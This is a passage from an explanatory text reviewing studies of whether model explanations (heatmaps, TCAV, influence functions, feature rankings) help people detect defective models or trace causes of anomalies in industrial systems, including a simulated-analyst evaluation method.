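Participants rated the defective model slightly higher than the healthy one when they saw integrated-gradients heatmaps, but 1.5 to 1.8 points lower when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps. The odd backgrounds were present with all three methods, so this difference suggests that the gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps influenced people's judgement. Adebayo and colleagues emphasize that some participants still recommended the defective model, even though most said that the heatmap hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected.

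The study had no group that saw predictions without heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues included one in a 2022 study with 200 participants. They also warned half of the groups that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. They tested SmoothGrad and two explanation methods that don't score pixels. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept chosen in advance, such as floppy ears or a hospital tag. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

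| Explanation | Healthy model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Healthy model, warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions had no way to recognize the defective model, and those who had been warned gave it a higher median rating than the healthy one. Among people who had not been warned, each kind of explanation lowered the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered only the defective model's rating, but influence functions lowered the healthy model's rating by the same amount, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

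Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective without a warning, because a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. That standard is reasonable if the rating is the final decision. But a one-point drop could still be valuable if a doubtful rating leads a company to run more tests. The study doesn't track what happens after the rating.

Only TCAV led participants to reject the defective model, and only after a warning. TCAV has an advantage over a heatmap because it names the suspected signal. But an engineer who already suspects a signal can test the model on it directly, as with the hospital tag.

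The participants may not resemble the engineers who would do this work. Of the 200, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. But expertise might not help much. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it hard to debug even a linear model of house prices when they could see its coefficients.

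Neither study scored whether participants had identified the defect. A participant who gave the model a 2 because it relied on the canyon would count the same as one who gave it a 2 because the heatmap looked messy, although only the first could tell an engineer what to fix. The 2020 study did ask for reasons, but both participants could have given the reason "did not highlight the part of the image that I expected".

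### What plant operators say they would find useful

Fung and colleagues came closer to studying the search for a cause by surveying seven people who work with industrial control systems in areas such as power transmission and manufacturing. All had experience with rule-based anomaly detectors, and four had used ones based on machine learning. Several complained of false alarms, and two said that alerts came with too little context to trace the cause.

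The researchers showed participants a sample ranking for one attack on the SWaT water plant, varying how many features it included and the chance that such a ranking would leave out the manipulated component. Participants rated each version from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The table gives the average rating, with the chance of omission in brackets.

| Features shown | High omission rate | Medium omission rate | Low omission rate |
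|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

The omission rate strongly affected the ratings. A list of ten features was rated 4.29 with a 5% chance of missing the responsible feature and 1.57 with a 40% chance. But the high ratings were for lower omission rates than any of Fung and colleagues' methods achieved. The high omission rates roughly match those of raw-error ranking with one of their detectors, and the medium rates match those of their best combination of methods. The relevant ratings for existing methods are therefore between 1.29 and 3.14.

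Fung and colleagues recommend showing 10 to 20 features. Longer lists got higher ratings, mainly because they were less likely to omit the culprit. When two lists had the same omission rate, the shorter one usually did at least as well. At a 10% omission rate, for example, five features scored 4.14 and 20 scored 3.14. The exception was the 5% rate, where 20 features scored 0.14 higher than ten, a difference equal to one of seven people raising a rating by one point.

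A list of all 34 features, which omits nothing, was rated only 2.43. This is odd, because the features were in order of their scores, so an operator could stop after ten rows and have read the same thing as the ten-feature list. The low rating suggests that people were judging how manageable the list looked, or that they wanted to know how far down the cause was likely to be.

These ratings measure stated usefulness. Nobody had to find a manipulated valve, so the survey can't show whether a ranking would speed up the search. Opinions may be a poor substitute for such a test. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite several studies in which people's confidence or their ratings of explanations didn't predict how well they performed. One, by Buçinca and colleagues, also found that how well people could use an explanation to predict a model's output didn't indicate how well they would do at a real task.

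The survey is still useful for designing a better experiment. Participants said they would use a ranking to choose which diagnostic tests to run, or combine it with logs from the control system. A realistic experiment would therefore give operators those logs and let them run diagnostic tests, then record how long they took to name the right component and how many healthy ones they inspected first.

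### A simulated analyst

Experiments with professionals are expensive, and three fraud analysts can compare only a few methods. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, replaced the person with a program. The program receives an anomaly's features one at a time, in the order given by an explanation method, until it can confidently classify the observation as abnormal. A method scores well if the program needs few features.

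They built the program using data in which every observation was labeled normal or anomalous. They trained a random forest on each possible subset of the features to estimate the probability that an observation is normal, so a dataset with ten features needs 1,023 forests. The simulated analyst recognizes an anomaly when this probability falls to a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The final score is the number of features needed to reach the threshold, averaged over the three thresholds.

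Suppose the first feature lowers the probability to 0.6, the second to 0.25 and the third to 0.08. The analyst needs two features at the threshold of 0.3 and three at each of the others, so the score is 2.67.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested four explanation methods on more than 10,000 sets of data derived from seven public datasets. Two methods first show the features that look most unusual, either alone or in combination with those already shown. The other two, which they call dropout methods, favour features whose removal makes the observation look more normal, much like feature ablation. All four beat a random order. The dropout methods were never significantly better than the other two, and were significantly worse on four of the seven datasets. In a larger test on network intrusions with 41 features, the analyst needed only about one feature on average when it saw the most unusual ones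 first.

The researchers suspect that removing a single feature often changes the detector's score too little to give a reliable ranking. Redundant features can cause this, as repeated passages of text did with leave-one-out. If two thermometers in the same tank both read far too high, a slightly odd pressure reading could rank above both.

Siddiqui and colleagues could also separate the effects of a bad explanation from those of a bad detector, which would be hard with human analysts. They did this by giving the explanation methods the simulated analyst's probabilities instead of the detector's. Adding the most informative feature at each step was then nearly as good as the best possible choice on six of the seven datasets. With the real detector, it had been clearly worse on three. The analyst therefore probably needed some of the extra features because of how the detector measured unusualness.

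Researchers can use a program like this in place of people to compare many rankings by how much information their first few features contain. But it doesn't reproduce the effects of people getting tired, distrusting the ranking or misreading a chart, and it has been trained on labelled examples to recognise anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a different kind of model might favour different explanations.

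Their score counts only real anomalies, so it doesn't penalize a method that makes false alarms look convincing. Showing the strangest feature first persuades the analyst quickly when something is wrong, but it might do the same when a harmless observation has one strange value. To dismiss false alarms, an analyst would also need evidence that the observation is normal.

The simulated analyst does not look for a cause either. In the clogged filter example, a method would get a perfect score of one feature by ranking the tank level first, and might do worse by ranking the filter first if the filter's own readings were less unusual.

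Researchers could instead train the program to name the faulty component and count how many features it needs before it names the right one. This would test whether a ranking contains the information needed for a diagnosis. SWaT's 32 attacks are too few to train such a program, but a plant simulator could produce thousands. Even if a ranking contains the information, an operator might not act on it, just as some participants saw a heatmap of the background and still recommended the model.
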